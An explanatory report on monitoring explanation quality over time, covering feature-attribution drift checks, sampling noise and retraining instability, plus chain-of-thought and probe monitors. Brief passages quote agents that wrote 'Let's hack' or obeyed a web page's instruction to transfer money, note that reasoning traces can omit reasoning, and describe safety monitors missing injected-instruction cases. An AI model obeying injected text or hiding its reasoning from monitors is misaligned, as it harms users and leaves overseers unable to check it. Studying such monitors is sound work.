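# Can explanation quality be monitored as a metric over time?

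## What explanation quality means and what a metric over time requires

Many organisations that use machine-learning models to help decide on loans, block payments or control AI agents on people's computers also keep explanations of those models. An explanation is an output offered as an account of why a model behaved as it did, and its quality is the accuracy of that account. Operators already track a model's error rate from week to week, and they would like to track the quality of its explanations in the same way.

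A bank might use a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will default, and a dashboard to show how much each input contributed to the model's scores, averaged over each month. If the contribution of "income" halves from one month to the next, there are several possible causes. A marketing campaign may have brought in applicants whose incomes are all near the average, so income affects their scores very little. Someone may have retrained the model, so that it now relies on account balances instead. The software that computes the contributions may also have changed. According to Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression*, these contributions are approximations that can shift dramatically with the number of samples used to compute them, and they also depend on the baseline against which the software compares each applicant. Finally, the drop may just be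 noise.

Google had a case of this kind in October 2019. Taly and Sato (2021), in *Monitoring feature attributions*, describe an alert that one input to a large recommendation model had lost importance, at the same time as the model's accuracy fell sharply. An engineer retrained the model, two other inputs gained importance in its place, and quality recovered. The cause was an infrastructure migration, after which the input was missing for many examples. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* lists other common causes, including new data sources, logging changes, seasonal shifts in who uses the service, and updates to another model upstream. The chart alone does not show which of these causes is responsible.

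### Three kinds of explanation

The bank's dashboard shows feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Suppose the average predicted chance of default is 10% and one applicant's is 25%. An attribution might assign 9 of the extra 15 percentage points to a low income and 8 to missed payments, and subtract 2 for a long time in the same job. In SHAP, a widely used family of methods, the scores approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) defines the Shapley value for a feature such as income as a weighted average, over every subset T of the other features, of how much the prediction changes when income is added to T. With p features, the weight of each subset is |T|!(p − |T| − 1)!/p!, the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of T come before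 income. The scores always add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give examples from agents that misbehaved, such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The second line shows that the agent obeyed text on a web page and not its user. Korbak and colleagues also caution that these traces are incomplete, since a model can do part of its reasoning without writing it down.

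A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, to detect some property such as harmful intent in a request. A typical probe, described in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), turns the activations into one score and flags the prompt if the score reaches a threshold. As an explanation, this single label is less detailed than the narrative in a chain of thought. Gao (2026) also notes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a successful probe shows that information is accessible in the activations, but not that the information caused the behaviour.

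### Faithful, stable, convincing

Faithfulness, usually called fidelity for attributions, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the two must be kept separate, and they give the example of an imaginary tool that highlights words in a text. The tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the tool make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights indicate a correct answer, but the highlights don't show how the model reached that answer. User satisfaction and user performance are therefore not valid measures of faithfulness. A judge who trusts a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score may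 be worse off than one who has no explanation.

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. It is appealing as a metric to monitor because it takes little computation and doesn't require knowing the model's real reasons. But a tool can easily be stable without explaining anything. For example, a tool that printed "income 40%, debts 35%, account age 25%" for every applicant would be perfectly stable.

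In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) define an explanation's sensitivity as the most it can change when the input changes slightly. They observe that the explanation with the lowest sensitivity is a "vacuous constant explanation", so they pair sensitivity with a second measure, infidelity. For an input x, a model f, an attribution vector Φ and a substantial perturbation I, infidelity is the average of (I·Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])², the squared gap between the change in output that the attributions imply and the actual change. A constant explanation scores perfectly on sensitivity but will not necessarily do well on infidelity.

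Some real methods have come close to the constant tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites work by Adebayo and colleagues on explanation methods whose output stayed the same after the researchers randomised the model's weights. Ozechi (2026) reports a milder case in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, which followed a fraud detector through four successive periods. The ranking of important features stayed similar, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring periods. Ozechi then replaced each transaction's five top-ranked features with typical values and measured how far the detector's score moved. That effect shrank by 9.1% from the first period to the last. The study covers only one dataset and one detector, and part of the decline may not reflect worse explanations. Importance also spread over more features, so the top five would carry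 less weight even in a perfectly accurate explanation.

### Monitoring with explanations and monitoring of explanations

The bank's dashboard monitors the model *with* explanations, treating a change in their content as a warning about the model or its data. Monitoring *of* explanations means checking whether they are still accurate. Most existing tools only monitor with explanations. Cloud services sell this as a feature. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, for instance, describes an automatic alert when the ranking of features differs too much from the ranking in the training data. Ozechi observes that operators rarely monitor fidelity with the discipline they apply to performance.

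Mougan and colleagues formalize monitoring with explanations as explanation shift, a statistical comparison between the explanations of a model's predictions on familiar data and those on new data. Their detector is a second classifier trained to distinguish old attributions from new ones. If it does no better than chance, there is no shift. In their toy example, a model sums two inputs. In training, the first ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, and in the new data the ranges swap. The sums have the same distribution as before, so a chart of predictions stays flat, but the attributions change. In this simple model, an input's Shapley value is its value minus its training average, so the first input's attributions rise from around 0 to around 1 and the second's fall to around −1. The detector correctly reports a shift because the inputs have changed, but this doesn't indicate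 a change in the attributions' accuracy, since they are correct both before and after the swap.

The opposite case is more troublesome for the bank. Someone retrains the model, and the attributions describe the new model less well than they described the old one, but the income chart and the rest of the dashboard don't change. An alarm based on explanations that are only roughly faithful can still be useful if it tends to go off when something breaks. But an engineer who inspects the income data because the alert names income is relying on the explanation being true.

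### Why nobody can simply check

Two kinds of ground truth are missing here, the outcome and the model's real reasons. Taly and Sato point out that in fraud detection and credit lending, the correct label for a prediction may lag by days, weeks or months. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) treats this gap as the defining problem of monitoring before predictions reach users. The bank eventually learns who defaulted, but it never learns why the model gave an applicant 25%, because nobody has an independent record of the model's real reasons. People can't supply that record by judgement either, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them.

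Researchers use substitutes, most commonly changing the input and observing the output. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) covers two standard versions. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction changes when the features the explanation ranks highest are removed, and sufficiency measures how well those features support the prediction on their own. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) also favours systematic intervention over subjective assessment. However, an applicant with a blanked-out income may not resemble any real applicant, so the model's response to such a case may reveal little about ordinary ones.

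To test written reasoning, researchers can plant a hint or bias in the prompt, confirm that it changes the answer, and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 did not acknowledge such biases. Researchers usually test probes and other monitors against labelled incidents, such as prompts that people have marked as harmful or runs in which an agent demonstrably carried out an attacker's instruction. These labels record what happened but not why. Because each of these methods relies on its own assumptions, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, in which conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

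### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or in the model. In real drift (also "concept drift"), the relation changes. For example, interest rates rise, and an income that used to cover the loan repayments no longer does. In virtual drift (also "covariate drift"), the inputs change because different people apply, but the relation stays the same. The two can happen together, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls mixed drift. In label shift (also "prior shift"), the balance of outcomes changes. For example, more applicants default, but defaulters and non-defaulters each look the same as before.

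Label shift changes accuracy, precision and the F1 score even when the model stays the same, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation* (2026) explains. Suppose a model consistently flags 80% of future defaulters and 5% of everyone else. If one applicant in ten defaults, 64% of its flags are correct, but that falls to 25% if only one in fifty does. Someone who scores explanations by how often they accompany a correct flag would then wrongly record a sharp drop in explanation quality.

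Drift also varies in pace. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurrent drift. Abrupt drift happens in a single step, while incremental drift is a slight change at every step. In gradual drift, old and new patterns coexist for a while, and in recurrent drift, an old pattern returns. A dashboard that compares each month only with the one before is well suited to detecting an abrupt change like Google's migration, but it can miss an incremental one indefinitely.

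Changes to the model need separate treatment because replacing a language model with a newer version can change every explanation, even when the applicants, prompts and outcomes are identical.

### AUC and the operating point

Evaluators usually report the quality of a probe, or of any monitor that outputs a score, as its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Gao writes it as Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻), where S⁺ is the score of a random positive case and S⁻ that of a random negative one. For a monitor that detects harmful prompts, AUC is the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

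That formula contains no threshold, but an operator has to choose one. The operating point is the threshold at which the monitor raises an alert, together with the resulting false-positive and true-positive rates. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but harmless prompts that were just below the threshold now cross it. Shire and Kim measured this on 16 updates of public language models, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which for a service with 10,000 harmless prompts a day means about 1,500 false alarms instead of about 100. The AUC never moved by more than 0.0058 in their main comparisons. A change of subject matter can have a similar effect without an update. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), thresholds set for 5% false positives in one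 domain gave a median of 7% in others, and more than 25% in the worst.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) shows for object detection in vehicles that a new threshold compensates for shifted scores but cannot restore separation that the scores have lost. A monitor with a high AUC can also perform badly at its chosen threshold from the start. Gao reports a monitor with an AUC of 0.922 that, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, caught none of 38 cases in which an agent carried out an injected instruction. Gao treats this result as thinly supported because the study was planned for at least 40 such cases. Part of the gap between the AUC and the detection rate arises because the AUC was calculated on single attempts, while the false-alarm limit applied to sets of ten attempts at one task. A 5% alarm rate per attempt becomes 40% per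 set if the attempts are independent.

### Five requirements for a metric over time

A metric that operators can follow for years must be valid, repeatable, comparable across model versions, sensitive to real change, and resistant to optimisation.

A metric of explanation quality is valid if it measures faithfulness rather than something related, such as plausibility or the size of an intervention. A control helps to establish this. Ozechi replaced randomly chosen features as well as the top-ranked ones, and found that replacing the single top-ranked feature changed the score about 24 times as much as replacing a random one. The explanations were therefore identifying features that mattered to the detector.

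The metric should also give the same number for the same model and data, within a known margin. *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) dropped the attribution method LIME from its monitoring experiments because LIME does not meet this requirement. LIME explains a prediction by randomly perturbing the input and fitting a simple model to the results, so the experiments could not have distinguished changes caused by the random samples from changes caused by drift. An operator can estimate the margin by running the explainer several times on one day's data.

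Comparing scores over time is harder, because a faithfulness score is specific to a particular model. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) defines a faithfulness metric as a function of the input, the output, the explanation and the model. An update changes the model and often the output and explanation too, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 may mean that the explanations got worse or only that the model responds differently to the test.

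How sensitive a metric should be depends on what the operator wants to detect. Zafar and colleagues found attributions that stayed steady while the model's reliability collapsed. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, deliberately produced the same effect in a model that classifies networks. They made the background connections denser, which broke the model's statistical guarantee in all 30 runs, but their main attribution signal did not respond in any of them. A second signal, which tracked how importance was spread over parts of the network, did respond. The main signal failed as an alarm about harm, but Szandala and Raczkowski argue that it correctly reflected the model, which still relied on the same connections as before.

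Resistance to optimisation matters once the metric influences decisions. If developers train on a faithfulness score, or release whichever model scores best, they favour models that do well on the test, which may not be the ones with the most accurate explanations. The pressure can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues suggest that even a team that only uses a monitor to find and fix flaws in its training environments might, over many training runs, shape what its models write in their reasoning.

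## How feature attributions are tracked in production

Monitoring software scores every feature for each prediction, combines the scores into one number per feature, and compares those numbers with an earlier set. The contribution of "income" on a bank's dashboard, for example, is an average over thousands of explanations. Monitoring tools differ mainly in how they compare the numbers, and the method largely determines which changes set off an alert.

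### From one prediction to an importance profile

For a simpler version of the earlier example, suppose the bank's model uses only income and missed payments. An applicant with a low income and several missed payments again gets 25%, against an average of 10%. The Shapley value φⱼ is feature j's share of the extra 15 percentage points:

φⱼ = Σ [|T|!(p − |T| − 1)!/p!] × [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)], summed over every subset T of the other features

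Here p is the number of features, and v(T) is how far the model's average prediction moves from 10% once the features in T take this applicant's values. Suppose the low income alone moves it to 16% and the missed payments alone to 14%. Then v is 6 for income, 4 for missed payments, 15 for both together and 0 for the empty set. With two features, every weight is ½. Income gets ½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (15 − 4) = 8.5 points, and missed payments get ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (15 − 6) = 6.5. Together, the two features move the prediction 5 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits those 5 points equally.

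The number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so production systems approximate Shapley values. TreeSHAP computes them efficiently for models built from decision trees.

To describe the model as a whole, an operator has to combine these scores over many predictions. A plain average doesn't work, because positive and negative contributions cancel. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean, so each feature's Shapley values average exactly zero over the training data. Taly and Sato therefore describe averaging the absolute values. This gives one number per feature, and together these numbers form a global importance profile. The operator compares the live profile with a baseline from the training data or an earlier period. Because absolute values drop the sign, the profile would stay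 the same if a high income began to raise the predicted risk by as much as it used to lower it.

### Amazon SageMaker's ranking check

SageMaker AI is Amazon's platform for building and running machine-learning models. Its monitor computes global SHAP values on the training data, stores them as a baseline, and computes them again on live data at regular intervals. It then ranks the features by their live values and scores that ranking against the baseline with a measure called normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). AWS defines it through two sums:

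DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ)/log₂(i + 1) and iDCG = Σ a(fᵢ)/log₂(i + 1)

The function a gives a feature's baseline score, f′ᵢ is the feature in position i of the live ranking, and fᵢ is the feature in position i of the baseline ranking. The nDCG is DCG divided by iDCG. It equals 1 if the order hasn't changed, and it falls furthest when a feature with a high baseline score drops down the ranking. The monitor raises an alert if nDCG falls below 0.90.

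For example, a model might have baseline scores of 0.5 for feature A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. The logarithms for the first three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2, so iDCG is 0.5 + 0.3/1.585 + 0.2/2 = 0.789. If the live order is C, A, B, DCG is 0.2 + 0.5/1.585 + 0.3/2 = 0.665, and the nDCG is 0.84. If it is B, A, C, DCG is 0.3 + 0.5/1.585 + 0.2/2 = 0.715, and the nDCG is 0.91. The monitor raises no alert in the second case, although the model's most important feature has changed.

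| Live order | nDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | No |
| A, C, B | 0.98 | No |
| B, A, C | 0.91 | No |
| B, C, A | 0.86 | Yes |
| C, A, B | 0.84 | Yes |
| C, B, A | 0.81 | Yes |

The live scores affect the nDCG only through their order. If A, B and C moved to 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the nDCG would still be 1, even though the model would rely on its features in a very different way. If the *baseline* scores are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, even a complete reversal gives 0.97, so no reordering could trigger an alert at a threshold of 0.90. That threshold is therefore strict for a model that depends heavily on a few features and very lax for one that relies on its features about equally.

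The alert gives little information for starting an investigation. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* explains that the alert has no field for a feature, because the score covers all features together. Its sample log also contains a message that a score of 0.76 "exceeds threshold 0.9", which can confuse a reader who doesn't know that lower scores mean more drift.

New customers can no longer use this check, because AWS closed SageMaker Model Monitor to them on 30 July 2026 (*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*). Existing customers can continue, but AWS plans no new features. AWS's *Clarify availability change* announces the same for Clarify, the component that computes the SHAP values, and directs users to the open-source SHAP library that Clarify uses. Customers who switch can track attribution drift as another metric in their own scheduled pipelines, where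 they choose the comparison and the threshold. If a bank chooses a measure other than nDCG, it cannot compare its new scores with its old ones.

### Google Vertex AI's skew and drift checks

Vertex AI, Google Cloud's counterpart to SageMaker, compares the sizes of features' contributions. It can check for training-serving skew, which is a gap between a feature's attributions in production and in the training data, and for prediction drift, which is a significant change in production attributions over time. The drift check doesn't need the training data. Monitoring jobs run every 24 hours by default and can run hourly.

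The method that Taly and Sato describe takes the difference between each feature's average absolute attributions in the two periods, measured in the units of the prediction. If income's average absolute attribution falls from 9 percentage points to 4.5, the difference is 4.5 points, and a bank with a threshold of 3 points gets an alert about income. On SageMaker, the same fall would leave the nDCG at 1 as long as income kept its place in the ranking.

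Operators can also add up the attributions of related features and monitor the total. Google Cloud's example is a credit model with separate features for a loan's grade, sub-grade and purpose. Grade and sub-grade carry much the same information, so if a retrained model relies less on grade and more on sub-grade, both attributions change but the group's total may barely move.

Taly and Sato acknowledge that monitoring attributions can miss some failures. In one of their examples, the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, but the model outputs the first input and ignores the second. The model is always right on the training data, where the second input is always 0, and always wrong in production, where it is always 1. The attributions don't change, because the first input varies as it did before and the second still contributes nothing. Monitoring the inputs would have revealed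 the problem immediately, so Taly and Sato recommend monitoring both inputs and attributions.

### What Google and Meta caught

Google's alert of October 2019 is the best-known success of attribution monitoring. Among a recommendation model's many inputs, it correctly identified one that had lost importance after being damaged in a migration. A separate team supplied that input, so the engineer responsible for the model had no direct view of the migration. The attributions also appear to have been correct, since an input that is missing for many examples contributes less.

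This story is limited evidence. Taly and Sato published it in September 2021, in a post presenting Vertex AI's new attribution monitoring, and they chose a case in which the method worked. They do not report how many false alarms the monitor raised or how many faults it missed.

*Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy et al., 2024) describes a system at Meta for advertising models that train continuously on users' reactions. A single corrupted feature can do lasting damage to such models. If it inflates the predicted interest in an ad, the ad appears more often, users engage with it less than predicted, and these unusual results become training data for the next version of the model.

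Meta uses feature attributions to investigate anomalies in its model's predictions, not to detect them. An investigation starts when the number of engagements the model predicted differs greatly from the number observed. The software then takes examples from the period of the anomaly and from a control period, usually the same hour on the previous day. It runs both sets through one saved copy of the model that has trained on neither, so a change in the model can't explain a difference between them. It replaces each feature in turn with a fixed default value and records log(p̃/p), where p is the original prediction and p̃ the new one. (If the model predicts no engagement, it uses 1 − p̃ and 1 − p instead.) A feature's global importance is the median absolute value of its non-zero scores, multiplied by the share of examples in which its score is not zero. The software ranks features by how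 much their importance differs between the two periods, and an expert examines the top of the list. For a model with about 1,000 features and 10,000 examples per period, this takes roughly 20 million runs of the model.

Vishnampet and colleagues tested the attribution method on 11 cases, ten simulated and one based on a real fault. It placed 15 of the 22 corrupted features in the top 30, or 68%. A method that needs less computation, which looked for shifts in each feature's correlation with the prediction, found 7 of 20, or 35%. The attribution method found at least one corrupted feature in every case, while the correlation method did so in half of its ten cases. But when three randomly selected features were missing for half the examples, the correlation method found all three and the attribution method found only one. In the case based on a real fault, two features that normally had almost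 no influence had the largest shifts. Their importance rose from 0.0029 to 0.63 and from 0.0082 to 1.18.

The team also tried to use shifts in attributions as a continuous alarm, but it raised too many false alerts about corrupted features because the system could not tell faulty features from real changes in users' behaviour. Meta kept the continuous calculations mainly because they save time once an investigation has begun. Vishnampet and colleagues wanted a list that led engineers to the broken feature. A rough attribution can be good enough for that, and they write that accuracy was not their primary objective.

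Both accounts come from the companies that built the systems, and they describe past practice. They show that attribution monitoring has helped engineers find broken data, but not how often it works or how either company monitors its models today.

### Training a classifier to detect explanation shift

The checks described so far reduce each feature to one average. The explanation-shift detector of Mougan and colleagues instead uses the full set of attributions for every prediction. It works in four steps:

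1. Compute attributions for familiar data that the model did not train on, and label them 0.
2. Compute attributions for the new data with the same model, and label them 1.
3. Train a second classifier to predict the label from the attributions alone.
4. Measure its AUC on examples held back from its training. The further it rises above 0.5, the larger the shift.

If the second classifier is a simple linear model, its coefficients also indicate which features changed.

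Mougan and colleagues argue mathematically that monitoring attributions can be more sensitive than monitoring predictions. The attributions for a case add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, so if two predictions differ, at least one attribution must differ too. But attributions can also change while their sum stays the same, as in the example with the swapped ranges.

They argue against monitoring only the inputs because a change in a feature that the model ignores can cause a false alarm. Monitoring attributions avoids this, since such a feature always has a Shapley value of zero. Attributions can also reveal changes that tests on one input at a time miss. In one experiment, a model learned the product of two independent inputs, and the researchers then gave the inputs a correlation of 0.2 while keeping each input's distribution the same. A standard statistical test found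 no significant difference in either input (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the p-values for the attributions were below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

Two further experiments compared the detector with other methods. In the first, Mougan and colleagues gradually increased the correlation between two inputs. In the second, they trained a model to predict income using only white people's data, then added a growing share of data from Black people. The table gives the correlation between each method's score and the true size of the shift, with a boosted-tree model in both experiments.

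| What the method compares | Changing correlation | New group |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, by distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Inputs, one at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Order of feature importance (nDCG) | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The detector is the most consistent method, but it only slightly outperforms a simple comparison of predictions. It outperforms monitoring the inputs by a large margin only in the first experiment, and part of that margin may come from the choice of classifier. The detector was a logistic regression, a linear model, which can't detect a change in correlation from the raw inputs alone when the averages stay the same. A more flexible classifier might have done better on the inputs. nDCG, the measure SageMaker uses, clearly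 performed worst. In the experiment with the new group, it levelled off once the group made up more than about 20 to 40% of the data.

Mougan and colleagues also tested the detector on change over time. They trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to 2018 data from California, other states and Puerto Rico. The explanations shifted least in California, where only the year had changed, and most in Puerto Rico, mainly because of the place-of-birth feature.

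In real drift, the same applicants become more likely to default, but the bank's model and its inputs don't change, so the detector can't find it. For the same reason, Mougan and colleagues do not claim that the detector can predict a loss of accuracy.

### When attributions stay the same

In a September 2026 study, Zafar and colleagues found steady attributions in failing models. The study introduces FMMO, a monitoring framework that combines attributions with other signals. The researchers trained two kinds of tree-based model on several datasets and compared the features with the highest average TreeSHAP values before and after adding noise to the test data.

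In tests by Zafar and colleagues, feature attributions sometimes stayed the same when a model's performance fell. On synthetic data, one model's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, but its top five features and their order did not change. The same happened on a survey of household spending, where another model's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.79. On crime data, however, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.81 and only one of the original top three features remained in the top three. A milder kind of noise left one spending model's AUC at 0.87 and its top five features unchanged. Zafar and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect drift, but the attributions were right not to change, because the drift had done no measurable harm.

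Their most worrying example uses COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that researchers often use to study predictions of reoffending. After strong drift in age and race, the model's false-positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group, while accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group. Age was not among the top five features before or after the drift, so an auditor who looked only at that list would have had no warning. Even a perfect attribution would not reveal this harm directly, because it describes how the model reaches a score, and a false-positive rate also depends on who went on to reoffend.

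FMMO addresses this by raising an alert if any one of several signals changes, including a general drift detector, an estimate of accuracy from the model's own confidence, and a simple decision tree that imitates the model. This combination raised an alert in all 22 tested settings, but all of them contained drift. A monitor that always raised an alert would have scored just as well, and Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for false alarms. The decision tree looks especially prone to false alarms. For the spending model whose AUC stayed at 0.87, only two of the tree's top five features were the same before and after the noise.

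The study casts serious doubt on checks that depend on the order of the most important features, such as SageMaker's. It provides less evidence about the explanation-shift detector, which Zafar and colleagues did not run. A classifier that uses every attribution might detect a small increase in age's contribution even if age stayed outside the top five, but it is unclear whether it would have done so here.

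### What an alert establishes

An alert from any of these systems means that the attributions differ from an earlier set by more than some threshold. None of the systems checks whether an attribution matches what the model did, so an alert is not evidence that the explanations have become less accurate. In Google's case, the attributions changed because they reflected a real fault. A lack of alerts is not evidence of accuracy either, since a tool that gave every applicant the same explanation would get a perfect nDCG of 1 every month.

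## Why attribution scores move and whether their fidelity can be tracked

Attribution scores can move even when nothing relevant has changed. The explainer may draw a different random sample, or an engineer may retrain the same model on the same records and get a different ranking of features. A bank needs to know how large these movements are before it interprets a change in its income chart. It also needs a separate test of fidelity, because steady scores can still be wrong.

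### Sampling noise

Explainers that work with any model, such as Kernel SHAP and LIME, estimate their scores from samples. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by trying a limited number of feature subsets and filling in the missing features from background cases, usually a sample of the training data. LIME uses random variations of the case being explained. Changing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, changes the samples and therefore the scores.

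Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions of the same trained models five times, with a new sample of 100 background cases each time. In one example, a model refuses a loan with high confidence. The main factors in one run are the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan, but in another they are savings, the checking account and credit history. That case is unusual, since on the same small dataset the top-ranked feature overall stayed first in about 96 to 97% of runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs had different top features 42.9% of the time.

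An operator could easily miss this instability. The overall distance between two sets of scores almost never exceeded the threshold Hwang and colleagues set, probably because many features had such similar scores that a tiny change was enough to swap their order. More computation helps, but a single run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

Averages over many cases are usually steadier than single explanations, but noise still affects them because monitoring tools average absolute values, which noise makes larger. If a feature has no influence but its estimated score is randomly +1 or −1, its average absolute score is 1, not 0. If a bank used more samples to estimate each score, such features would appear less important. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) sensibly compares other effects with how much SHAP and LIME vary between seeds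 on identical cases.

### The choice of background data

Background cases are also part of the definition of a Shapley value. To calculate v(T) in the Shapley formula, the explainer takes the values of the features outside T from the background cases. Different background cases therefore give different Shapley values, even when the values are computed exactly.

Suppose that in a linear model, each extra $10,000 of income lowers the predicted risk of default by 2 percentage points. For an applicant who earns $30,000, income adds 4 points to the risk if the average income in the background data is $50,000, but 6 points if it is $60,000. If a bank updated its background data every month with recent applicants, the income attribution for this same applicant would change whenever the average income of recent applicants changed.

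K-means, a popular way to reduce noise, summarises the training data as a small set of typical cases. Hwang and colleagues found that this makes repeated runs agree much more closely, but the explanations can be far from those that use the full training data. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-data reference by more than the researchers' threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random samples.

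How much the background matters depends on the data and the method. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, so choosing between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) changed only the background for one case in each of four time-series datasets and found that Kernel SHAP was the most sensitive of the six methods it compared. *RelShap* (2026), by contrast, treats the choice as negligible as long as the reference data and the training data have similar distributions. Drift breaks that condition, so an operator who wants a comparable series should keep the background fixed and record any change to it.

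### Correlated features and retraining

If two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) explains how chance decides between them in boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The feature that the first tree happens to use absorbs the signal that both features share. If their correlation is ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other feature's variance is left to explain anything. Under simplifying assumptions, the feature used first ends up 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the other, or about 5 times at a correlation of 0.9. The measured imbalance at that correlation was much smaller, with trees splitting on the feature used first about 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as on the other, depending on tree depth.

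Caraker and colleagues derive from this a limit on every ranking method. Suppose one of two equally good models relies more on income and the other relies more on salary. A complete ranking, which orders every pair of features, must put either income or salary higher, say income. If the ranking has to be the same for both models, it is wrong about the model that relies more on salary. So no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. A ranking can still be accurate for one particular model, but it can't be expected to stay accurate after the model is retrained.

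Rank reversals between correlated features are common. For each of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models that differed only in their seeds. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features had its usual importance order reversed in more than 10% of the models. They also simulated a lender with several related income features and trained 25 models. The main reason for refusal depended on the model for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants. Correlation alone doesn't cause these reversals. On real data from Lending Club, a US loan company, every correlated pair was stable because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

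A test on neural networks, using breast cancer data, separated the effect of retraining from sampling noise. It counted how many of the 435 pairs of features had an unstable order.

| What changed between runs | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| Sample of 50 background cases, same network | 11% |
| Sample of 200 background cases, same network | 4% |
| Random seed used to train the network | 87% |

In the comparisons by Hwang and colleagues, retraining usually caused more disagreement than sampling on small datasets, while sampling caused more on large ones. The breast cancer dataset has only 569 cases, so the two studies are consistent. For a bank with millions of records, an explainer that draws few samples may cause more disagreement than retraining with a new seed.

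Small changes can build up over many updates. Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times on synthetic data with highly correlated features, adding 5% noise in each round. The correlation between feature rankings fell from 1 to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, before rising to 0.42 by the end. Some of this drift reflects real changes in the data, but the drift makes a comparison with a baseline from dozens of versions ago hard to interpret.

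Their remedy is to train at least 25 models, average the attributions and report features as tied when the average can't separate them. The averaged ranking is stable, but it describes what models of this kind tend to learn, not the particular model that refused the applicant. For a monitoring chart, adding up the attributions of related features, as Google suggests, seems preferable because the total still describes the deployed model. Other summaries can also be stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) found that correlations between attributions for image regions stayed stable across training seeds, even though individual attribution maps can vary.

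### Small input changes and disagreement between methods

Attributions can also change sharply between two nearly identical inputs. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for image changes too small for people to see that altered the attribution map as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They tested three attribution methods on 512 labelled photographs from ImageNet and found that these changes could move the highlighted area to a completely different part of the picture.

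A deep network behaves roughly like many flat surfaces joined at edges, and a gradient-based attribution measures the slope at the input. A tiny step across an edge can therefore change the slope completely, and both attributions may still accurately describe the model at their own points. These results describe the worst changes that a deliberate search could find, so they don't show how much ordinary noise would move a monthly average.

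Different attribution methods can also disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% had encountered such disagreements in daily work. This doesn't necessarily mean that one method is wrong, because methods can measure different things. A gradient shows the effect of a very small change in the input, while a Shapley value compares the case with the whole background dataset.

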